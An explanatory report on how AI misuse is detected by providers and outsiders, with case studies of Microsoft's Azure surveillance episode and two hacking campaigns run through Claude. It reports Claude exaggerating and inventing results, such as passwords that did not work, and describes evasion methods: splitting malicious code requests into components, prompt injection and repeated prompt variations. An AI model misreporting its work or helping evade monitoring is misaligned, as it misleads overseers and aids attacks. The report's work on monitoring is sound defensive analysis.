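# Journalism, leaks and open-source investigation as detectors of AI misuse

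## Who can notice AI misuse, and what each can see

Companies that sell AI models and cloud services look for customers who misuse them, but outsiders also find misuse, sometimes first. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking, fraud and propaganda operations that investigators at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, identified and stopped. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit only after reporters revealed that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

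A *provider* is a company that runs an AI model or a cloud service and can suspend a customer's access to it. *Misuse* is use that breaks the law or the provider's rules, or violates other people's rights. Examples include a person having a chatbot write fake emails from a bank, or an agency running a surveillance system on rented servers in breach of its contract.

In a malfunction, by contrast, the system does something harmful that its user did not ask for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, with tools such as a browser or a command line) that altered a user's computer until it no longer worked. The paper uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which lists "use" and "malfunction" as separate routes to harm. Misuse and malfunction can overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides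 an instruction in, say, an email, and the agent that processes the email follows it. The agent's owner sees a malfunction, but the attacker has misused the agent.

AI misuse can occur before anyone is harmed. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard", which would include a gang drafting scam letters it has not yet sent. Providers also ban accounts at this stage, often without learning whether anyone was later harmed.

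### How a provider searches for misuse

*Provider monitoring* is the provider's own search for misuse. It begins with classifiers, programs that estimate whether part of a conversation contains a given type of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a Claude model prompted or trained to detect one type of violation. To detect known images of child sexual abuse, software computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known material. If a classifier indicates that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the model's hidden prompt to change its answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether.

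Many requests give a classifier little evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. One Russian-speaking malware developer got refusals when asking for malicious code outright. The developer then asked for components, including code to extract passwords saved in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

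So providers also examine accounts over time. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an automated propaganda operation whose individual messages look harmless. Its staff compare each suspicious account with typical usage and investigate unusual spikes in activity. They also check their findings against outside sources such as industry reports and posts on hacker forums.

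Human investigators then review the activity to learn what the actor was doing, identify the actor where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the classifiers and share what they learned when relevant, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Reading customers' conversations is sensitive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI's reviewers can go to the police if they decide that a user poses an imminent threat to others.

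The public learns of a small part of this work, mainly through *threat reports*, in which a provider describes misuse that it says it has found and stopped. OpenAI reported on a little over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Bans are far more numerous. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025. For the second half, *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developers' site, quotes a company figure of 1.45 million. Those later bans include accounts that broke the rules on which countries may use Claude, so the total is not a count of dangerous users. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as notable and novel rather than typical.

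Appeals are only a weak check on whether bans are correct. In the first half of 2025, users appealed about 35,000 bans, roughly 5% of the total, and won about 1,000 of those appeals. But a wrongly banned user may open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

### How well the monitoring works

The best published numbers are for the first step, automated monitoring. A common design uses a second language model to check the text going into and out of the main one. The 2026 paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, about Google's models, describes input and output monitors as standard for the most advanced systems, but notes that text-based ones can add considerable delay and computation. An alternative that needs less computation is a probe, a small classifier that works on the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

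*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that researchers at the AI company Reflection AI built to detect hacking-related misuse. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On test material, it detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a separate language model. In one test with 64 simultaneous users, the probe ran on a separate, extra processor and slowed the system by only 0.6%.

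Performance in practice may be lower than this score. Another language model labelled the content, and it left a piece unlabelled when its reasoning did not settle whether the piece was harmful. The score may therefore leave out some of the hardest cases, where the same request could come from an attacker or a defender.

When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate monitor can be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and that a monitor catches 93% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 93 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be right. Alfano and colleagues used deliberately difficult harmless conversations, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than this. Still, a provider cannot just ban everyone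 whom a classifier flags, and the slower work on accounts and by human reviewers remains necessary.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found that good monitors could tell harmful sessions from harmless ones, but were poor at identifying when the harm occurred if a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps.

In both studies, the researchers knew which test sessions were harmful. A provider doesn't know this about its live traffic. It knows only about the misuse that it catches or that someone else finds, so test scores can't show what share of real misuse it detects.

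### What a provider cannot see

Some business customers get extra privacy through *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI acknowledged a drawback in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026): its existing checks for such customers judged each interaction alone, although some serious risks become visible only across several. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Each attempt looks like a single odd request, and the attack becomes obvious only when the provider can compare stored attempts.

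Anthropic first responded by requiring business customers of its strongest models, from June 2026, to accept storage of their prompts and outputs for 30 days. People could review this data only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag. OpenAI instead developed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search for patterns across a customer's interactions. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but never the text. The rollout began on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

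Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the conversations and sends any flags to the customer's security team. The system reached public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud company's can review the content.

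This suits a bank whose employee has gone astray, or whose password a thief has stolen. Anthropic reports that misuse of stolen customer credentials does happen, and a bank has every reason to act on such an alert. It suits the case of a dishonest customer much less well. If the organisation as a whole is misusing the model, its own staff receive the warning and decide what to do about it. OpenAI keeps somewhat more of a grip, since it can use the alert category to decide on enforcement, but its staff still cannot read the conversation and judge what it was for. (Apparent child abuse images are an exception, which OpenAI retains for human review even under zero data retention.)

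A second gap arises when people spread their work over several companies' tools. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was finding more operators who did this. A propaganda operation, probably Russian in origin, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. A group of Chinese-language accounts researched how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). OpenAI could not establish whether they went ahead or which model they used. OpenAI linked another operation across two companies only because Anthropic had published details that OpenAI recognised from its own case.

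A provider may see only an unrepresentative part of an operation. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America whose members had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

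Anyone can download the files of an *open-weight model* and run it on a private computer, which leaves the provider no account to watch or suspend. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but cannot tell when a user has got around that training. Outsiders can detect misuse of a privately run model only through its effects or through people who know about it.

### What outsiders can see

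*Outside detection* means that someone other than the provider discovers the misuse. A provider looks for misuse mainly in prompts and account records. Outsiders rarely have those, so each kind of outsider depends on some other trace.

To uncover AI misuse, a reporter first needs someone who knows about it and will talk, and then usually a second person or a document to confirm the account. Sources can explain the purpose of a request, which a prompt log may not show. For example, an employee can tell a reporter that the "customer database" in a coding request was really a list of dissidents. Reporters are more likely to detect misuse by a large organisation, where many people know what is going on, than by a fraudster who works alone.

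A *leak* is the disclosure of non-public documents or testimony to outsiders without the organisation's consent. Contracts, internal messages and planning papers can show who ordered a system and what it was for. Documents from the organisation misusing AI may reveal the whole plan but not which company's model it used, while documents from the model's provider may show what its managers knew and when. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to the employer, a regulator or the public. Many whistleblowers leak nothing because they report only to their employer or a regulator. If the recipient keeps the report private, the misuse can stay hidden from everyone else for a long time.

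Security firms rely on technical evidence such as malicious files on a victim's computer, phishing emails and the addresses of servers that control the malware. This evidence shows an attack in detail, but often not whether AI was involved. An AI provider sees the request for code but not the attack. Public reports can help connect the two, though not always. OpenAI linked one group of accounts to hacking campaigns that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described, in part because an email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Another group's activity resembled a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that a third firm, Trellix, had documented, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in that campaign.

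*Open-source investigation* (OSINT) uses only publicly available material, such as posts, websites, scans of the internet and official records. Investigators can detect misuse this way only if it, or some by-product of it, appears in public. Propaganda must appear in public to reach an audience. Criminals also sometimes boast, and OpenAI observed members of Russian-speaking criminal groups posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. Private fraud and espionage leave much less public evidence. Traces can also disappear once people start looking for them. After months of online discussion of long dashes as a sign of machine-written text, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out.

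Victims may notice the harm, such as a faked photograph or an emptied account, before any expert does, but they usually lack proof that a model was involved, let alone which one. Ordinary users may come across abusive material without being its target, and some providers give them a formal way to report it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside the company's own detection systems for the parts of Claude.ai that the Act covers.

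Incident databases are public collections of reported AI harms. They are built mostly from news articles, so they depend on these same channels, and they seldom contain the activity logs that would show how the misuse worked.

In practice, the line between a provider's own search and outside detection is less clear than the definitions make it. Anthropic's investigators take leads from "intelligence partners" and public sources as well as from their own tools. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials and signs of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safety training). It is reasonable to count a hired firm as part of the provider's search, but a security company that publishes a finding on its own initiative is an outsider, even if the provider later describes the finding in its own threat report.

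### Who noticed, who told the public, and what made the company act

Because a case can pass through several people or organisations, we need to distinguish who first noticed the misuse from who first told the public. *First detection* is the earliest moment at which someone recognised the misuse, whether or not they told anyone. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of the misuse to that moment. *Public disclosure* may come months or years after first detection, or never. It is much easier to date than first detection because articles and threat reports are dated, while people usually leave no dated record of a private suspicion.

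Outsiders have the most trouble establishing what made the company act. A ban the day after a newspaper article suggests that the article caused it, but the company may have been investigating for weeks. The company's own explanation is useful evidence, though the company is an interested party.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In January a gang starts using a chatbot to write letters posing as demands from the tax office. In March a bank clerk notices that several elderly customers have brought in letters with the same odd phrasing and tells the police, who open a file but say nothing in public. In May the chatbot's provider, which has heard nothing from the police, investigates a burst of activity from a dozen new accounts and bans them. In July a newspaper obtains the police file and prints the story.

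The clerk noticed first, two months after the misuse began. The newspaper told the public, and the provider acted on its own monitoring. Someone who read only the July article could easily conclude that the press had caught what the company missed. If the provider described the same gang in a threat report that autumn, its readers would probably credit the company with the discovery. Neither version would include the clerk.

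## Israeli military surveillance on Microsoft Azure

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence arm and roughly the counterpart of the US National Security Agency, lost some of its Microsoft services in September 2025. In 2022 it reportedly began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers rent storage, computing power and AI services. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so this was misuse under the company's own rules, whether or not a court would find the surveillance lawful. The Israeli military maintains that it acts within international law.

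### How the calls came to be on Azure

The fullest account of the project's origins is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, one version of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It traces the idea to Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021. In 2015, when Sariel was an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command, Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. An officer who served under Sariel described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects, but not those of millions.

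In late 2021, Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. According to the joint investigation, Sariel won Nadella's support for a customised, segregated area within Azure, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to let its officers use the cloud from their own bases. According to an internal document from early 2022, the engineers and the unit were in daily contact. Israeli sources said the project aimed to store "a million calls an hour". In 2023, Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

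A 2022 legal opinion from Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The ministry also warned that the Netherlands, where most of the military's Azure data ended up, was working on a similar law, but the project went ahead.

### The first reports and the first review

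The Associated Press (AP) reported on surveillance on Azure in February 2025, six months before the article that made Microsoft act. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) described the Israeli military's use of American AI and cloud services, with figures from internal company data. In March 2024, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was almost 200 times as high as before the Hamas attack of October 2023. By July 2024, the data it stored with Microsoft had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes).

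An Israeli intelligence officer who worked with the systems told the AP that the military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages, which it then transcribed and translated. AI matters here because it can turn millions of recordings, far more than people could listen to, into text that a computer can search. The AP had therefore published the central allegation before the August investigation, which added the size and location of the archive and the dealings that had led to it.

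Microsoft declined to comment to the AP. But its own employees were also protesting against its Israeli contracts, and that spring it carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In a statement of 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Defence Ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

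Neither limit explains why the review missed the archive, which was on Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft has not said in its published accounts whether the reviewers did not examine the ministry's storage in the Netherlands or examined it and saw nothing unusual.

### What the August investigation rested on

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published their findings on 6 August 2025. They drew on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained.

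The documents supported the claims about scale and business. They suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters equated this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though the data may not all have been audio. They could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. The Guardian later put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

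The reporters relied mainly on Israeli intelligence sources for what the archive contained and how it was used. Three of them said officers had used it to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Several other sources defended the project and said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The archive's existence is more credible because both critics and defenders described it. The claim about airstrikes has less support, and the investigators in Microsoft's later inquiry could not test it because they never opened the data.

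Before publication, a Microsoft spokesperson told the reporters that the company had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians through its services and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, the military said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May, which listed Azure cloud services and AI translation among the things it provided to the Defence Ministry.

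### Checking the story without opening the files

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review because the Guardian's report had raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out the review with help from a technical consultancy. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of the Defence Ministry.

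Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* explains that the investigators searched Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and never opened the ministry's files. This can work because a cloud company must know roughly what each customer uses in order to bill for it. If an intelligence unit stores thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands and runs AI tools, the provider's accounts should show heavy storage there and spending on those tools. Smith reported evidence of both and said it supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting".

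Consumption records alone cannot show that the stored files were phone calls, or whose calls they were. Emails between employees might, but Microsoft has not said whether they did. Microsoft disabled services to the ministry anyway. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, the company gave the ministry, which could open the files, a chance to show that its use of those services had complied with the terms. Microsoft reported no evidence of compliance from the ministry.

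Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting. He said it drew partly on sources outside Microsoft who had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Providers have good reasons to make that promise. Hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential material on rented servers, and few would do so if the provider's staff could open it whenever a newspaper made an accusation. If Microsoft had opened this archive, its staff or lawyers would also have listened to private calls that the callers had never agreed to share. But the promise protects the customer, not the people on the recordings, and when a customer is spying on others, it helps hide the spying.

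The conflict is sharper for a storage service than for a chatbot. An AI provider that scans conversations with classifiers has the user's request, which may reveal its purpose. A storage provider that doesn't look inside customers' files must judge from who the customer is, how much data the customer stores and what the provider's own staff have heard.

Those clues were available in this case. Privacy explains why Microsoft did not know what the files contained, but Microsoft's own records supported the Guardian's story within six weeks. Many of those records must have existed during the first review, and some since 2022. A very large store of data held abroad for an intelligence agency was reason enough to ask the customer what it was, and Microsoft could have asked without opening any files.

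### What Microsoft's own staff knew

The joint investigation suggests that some people at Microsoft knew more than others, whereas Smith's explanation treats the company as a single body that either had the information or did not. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data were, but heard that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said. Some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200.

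This evidence is limited because the source was on the Israeli side and was inferring what other people understood. The documents summarising the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians, which fits Microsoft's position, as reported by The Decoder, that Nadella was not told what kind of data the unit meant to store. The company also says he attended for only ten minutes. Microsoft's account does not explain why nobody at headquarters asked what the data were, at the meeting or in the years of work that followed.

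Within days of publication, the Guardian reported concerns that employees in Israel had hidden important details of the project from senior management, according to Arab News. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review had cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". IHRB relied on press reports for this. Still, a review based on interviews depends on candid answers, and the employees closest to the project had reasons to say little, including loyalty to their old unit and the secrecy rules of military work.

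*Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that a team from Microsoft's global management went to Israel in spring 2026 to examine the subsidiary's dealings with the Defence Ministry. The team reportedly summoned the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Haimovich left in May, as did several managers in the subsidiary's governance department, and Microsoft France temporarily took over running the office. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* adds that headquarters apparently feared that other bodies were also breaking Microsoft's terms and that the local branch knew or chose to ignore it.

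Microsoft has confirmed little of this. In its announcement, quoted by The National (2026), the company said only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth under his leadership. The employees' campaign group, No Azure for Apartheid, accused Microsoft of trying to hide its actions.

It is therefore unclear who first noticed the misuse. The officers who ran the archive knew about it from the start, but they don't count as detectors because they were carrying out the surveillance. If Microsoft employees in Israel understood what the audio was, the misuse was first detected inside the company, probably in 2022 or soon afterwards, and headquarters apparently never heard about it. If they did not, the first known detectors are the people who later spoke to reporters, and nobody has published when each of them recognised the problem. The entry in the OECD's public monitor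 of AI incidents, *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), is dated 6 August 2025, the day of publication, about three years after the storage began.

### The protests, and what made Microsoft act

Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid in 2024 to campaign against the company's contracts with Israel. Earlier in 2025, Microsoft fired two employees who protested, Neowin reported. In May, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In July, 60 investors holding a combined $80 million in shares demanded a review of how Microsoft monitored customers who misused its AI tools.

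The protests grew more confrontational after the Guardian's report. On 20 August, police arrested 20 people on Microsoft's campus, including current and former employees, and a week later several protesters occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired two employees over the occupation, according to Globes, while Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that four were fired over the protests. Company officials called the campaign a distraction from their efforts to investigate.

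The order of events suggests that the Guardian's August article prompted Microsoft to disable the services, though No Azure for Apartheid said that only its own sustained pressure had made this "unprecedented, but insufficient, win" possible. More than a year of campaigning, together with the AP's report in February, had led to a review that cleared the company. Within nine days of the August article, Microsoft announced a new review, and it named the Guardian as the reason in both the announcement and Smith's memo.

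The pressure probably still mattered. Microsoft cited its employees' concerns as a reason for the first review, and protesters in the president's office and worried shareholders would have made a precise allegation harder to ignore. The AP also claimed some of the credit. Its article *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) noted that Microsoft's action followed reports by both the AP and the Guardian.

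IHRB concludes that external journalism and the legal review that followed prompted Microsoft to act, and that internal criticism and whistleblowing did not. This distinction is too sharp, because the journalism depended on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company and the intelligence service. The newspaper reporting gave Microsoft's leadership information that some of its employees already had.

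### The data left before the cut-off

The suspension came too late to affect the archive. The Guardian reported that, within days of publication, Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Sources familiar with the transfer told the newspaper that the unit planned to store them on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. In *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, Fabian cites military officials who said that the unit had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. The legal scholar Yotam Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that officials also told Israeli news outlets that the military's operational capabilities had suffered no damage.

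The publicity that made Microsoft act also warned the customer. A private tip to Microsoft might have avoided that warning, but there is little reason to think the company would have acted on it, since it had cleared the ministry less than three months earlier. Freezing the archive would have been drastic in any case. Berger argues that companies must be extremely cautious before cutting a security agency off from data stored on their servers.

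Berger still sees a role for cloud companies in checking state surveillance, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and agencies police themselves poorly. But he asks where that check would end. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, and not just to hosting it, should it also worry about intelligence officers using Word, Excel or Windows? Agencies that fear being cut off may also stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones.

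Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had, by industry estimates, moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in recent months. Both companies serve the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. They are believed to have accepted terms that give the government more freedom in how it uses their services and make it hard for the companies to cancel. If those reports are right, Microsoft's enforcement led the units to move to providers with less power to restrict how their services are used.

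### The outcome of the review

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in the Guardian article *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the factual findings had not changed since September and that Microsoft would tighten its controls on work with national security agencies. It will strengthen its checks before signing such contracts and review its policies again when circumstances change, such as when a war begins. It will also give employees more guidance on what its rules allow and when to raise a concern.

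Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Such a clearance can bar an engineer from telling colleagues or managers what a project is for. Microsoft does not say that this happened in Israel, but the review would make sense if headquarters suspected it had.

Since autumn 2025, all Microsoft employees have been able to use a new channel, Trusted Technology Review, to report uses of the company's technology that they think break its policies. They can report anonymously, and the company's rules against retaliation apply, though these are separate from legal protection for whistleblowers. An engineer in Israel who guessed what the audio files were could now report it without going through local managers. The channel will be less useful when the employees who know most about a project approve of it, as some former members of Unit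 8200 may have done. Microsoft's list of measures doesn't include routine checks of usage records for signs of misuse, although such records helped confirm the story.

Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the suspension but called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the suspension "an important first step" and argued that years of reports by the United Nations, the media and human rights groups had given Microsoft ample reason to look harder at its Israeli business. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF held Microsoft up as an example to Amazon and Google, but complained that the company had not explained exactly which services it had suspended or fully disclosed its findings. The summary Microsoft published the following month did not fill those gaps. It gave no figure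 for the data involved and no account of what employees in Israel had known.

In December 2026 the Dutch organisation the Rights Forum and the campaign group Ekō asked the Dutch data protection authority to examine Microsoft's storage and processing of Palestinians' data. Unlike a newspaper, the authority can order a company to hand over its records. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands was running an Israeli military app that tracks Palestinians' movements.

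## Two hacking campaigns that used Claude

Unlike Microsoft, which did not look inside its customer's files, Anthropic can examine what customers ask Claude to do. It used that access in September 2025 to find a group of hackers. Three months later someone began using Claude to attack Mexican government bodies, and the first public account of that campaign came from Gambit Security, an outside security firm.

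### The campaign that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

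The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. An operator chose a target, and a program gave tasks to several copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as going from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

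At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not say which of its monitoring systems flagged it. During a ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It told the public in November, about two months after detection.

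On the available evidence, Anthropic was the first to notice the hacking and to tell the public, and it acted because of its own monitoring. A victim might have spotted the intruders earlier and kept quiet, but nobody has reported this. How long detection took is unknown because Anthropic gives no start date, but it was long enough for the hackers to get into several organisations. Anthropic also saw signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

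### What other experts could not check

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of attackers' servers or the fingerprints of malicious files, which defenders use to search their own networks for the same intruders. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher based in Britain, criticised this omission and said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who complained that Anthropic had also given no hint of how it had identified the attackers.

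Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the successful break-ins, the link to the Chinese state and Claude's share of the work. Anthropic named no victims. It said it was highly confident in the attribution but published no evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. Anthropic estimated Claude's share from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, but did not publish the data.

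Some sceptics also doubted that an AI agent could do what Anthropic described. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their view that agents still needed human input for tasks with many steps, and were little better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. This objection is much weaker now that outside firms have recovered logs of other attacks in which Claude ran thousands of commands on victims' systems. Those logs show that such attacks are possible, though they can't confirm the 80 to 90% figure for the Chinese campaign.

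Anthropic disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic's account is somewhat more credible because it includes a fact that made its product look worse. But the exaggeration also means that Claude's own reports of success are poor evidence of what the hackers stole.

Anthropic could have published the hackers' server addresses and still protected the victims' identities. Its September 2026 threat report includes such indicators for several groups. Anthropic also links a Russian espionage group in that report to Midnight Blizzard, which outside researchers already knew, and notes that Microsoft had separately described the group's method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi. Other firms can compare those claims with their own evidence, which they could not do with the claims about GTG-1002.

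### How Gambit found the Mexican campaign

Gambit is an Israeli start-up whose three founders are veterans of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that stored phone calls on Azure. According to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026), Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found publicly available evidence of recent attacks. One set of files contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Because the evidence was public, Gambit did not need a leak from Anthropic or help from a victim.

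Attackers can expose such files by accident. *Vibe Hacking*, by the security firm Trend Micro, describes a server the firm found that attackers used to control hacked machines. They had configured it so badly that outsiders could read its contents, including conversations with Claude. These conversations showed the attackers breaking into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Trend Micro compared its evidence with the technical indicators that Gambit later published and concluded that both firms had found the same group.

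Gambit may not have been the first to notice the attacks. Trend Micro says it observed the campaign "beginning in late 2025", but doesn't say when it discovered the conversations, so it may have tracked the hackers for a while without knowing that they used Claude. Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems and helped Gambit investigate, says in *AI in the Breach* that Gambit recovered its material in late February 2026, which would make the detection lag about two months.

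But Gambit published its first findings on 24 February, and by the next day Anthropic had investigated them and banned accounts. So Gambit probably found at least some of the logs earlier than Dragos's date suggests.

### The number of victims and records

In February, Gambit said that the activity had begun in December and lasted about a month. It reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details. The victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and the water utility in Monterrey. Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, reports at least ten victims, including one financial institution, in its summary *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack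 Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data*.

Gambit published a fuller technical report on 10 April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says that Gambit now counted nine government bodies and dated the campaign from late December to mid-February. The total may have fallen because Gambit no longer included the financial institution. The records now included 15.5 million vehicle registrations and the 195 million tax records.

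The 195 million records can't each belong to a different living Mexican, since the country has only about 130 million people. Tax files can also cover companies and people who have died, and the same person may appear more than once. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) refers to "citizen records", which makes it easy to mistake the figure for a count of people.

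The April report also measured how much the attackers relied on AI. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* cites Gambit's findings that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands on victims' systems and that Claude Code accounted for about 75% of the commands the attackers ran remotely. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mainly for analysis. A program sent it data from 305 internal servers, and it produced 2,597 reports. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the attackers broke into several victims manually.

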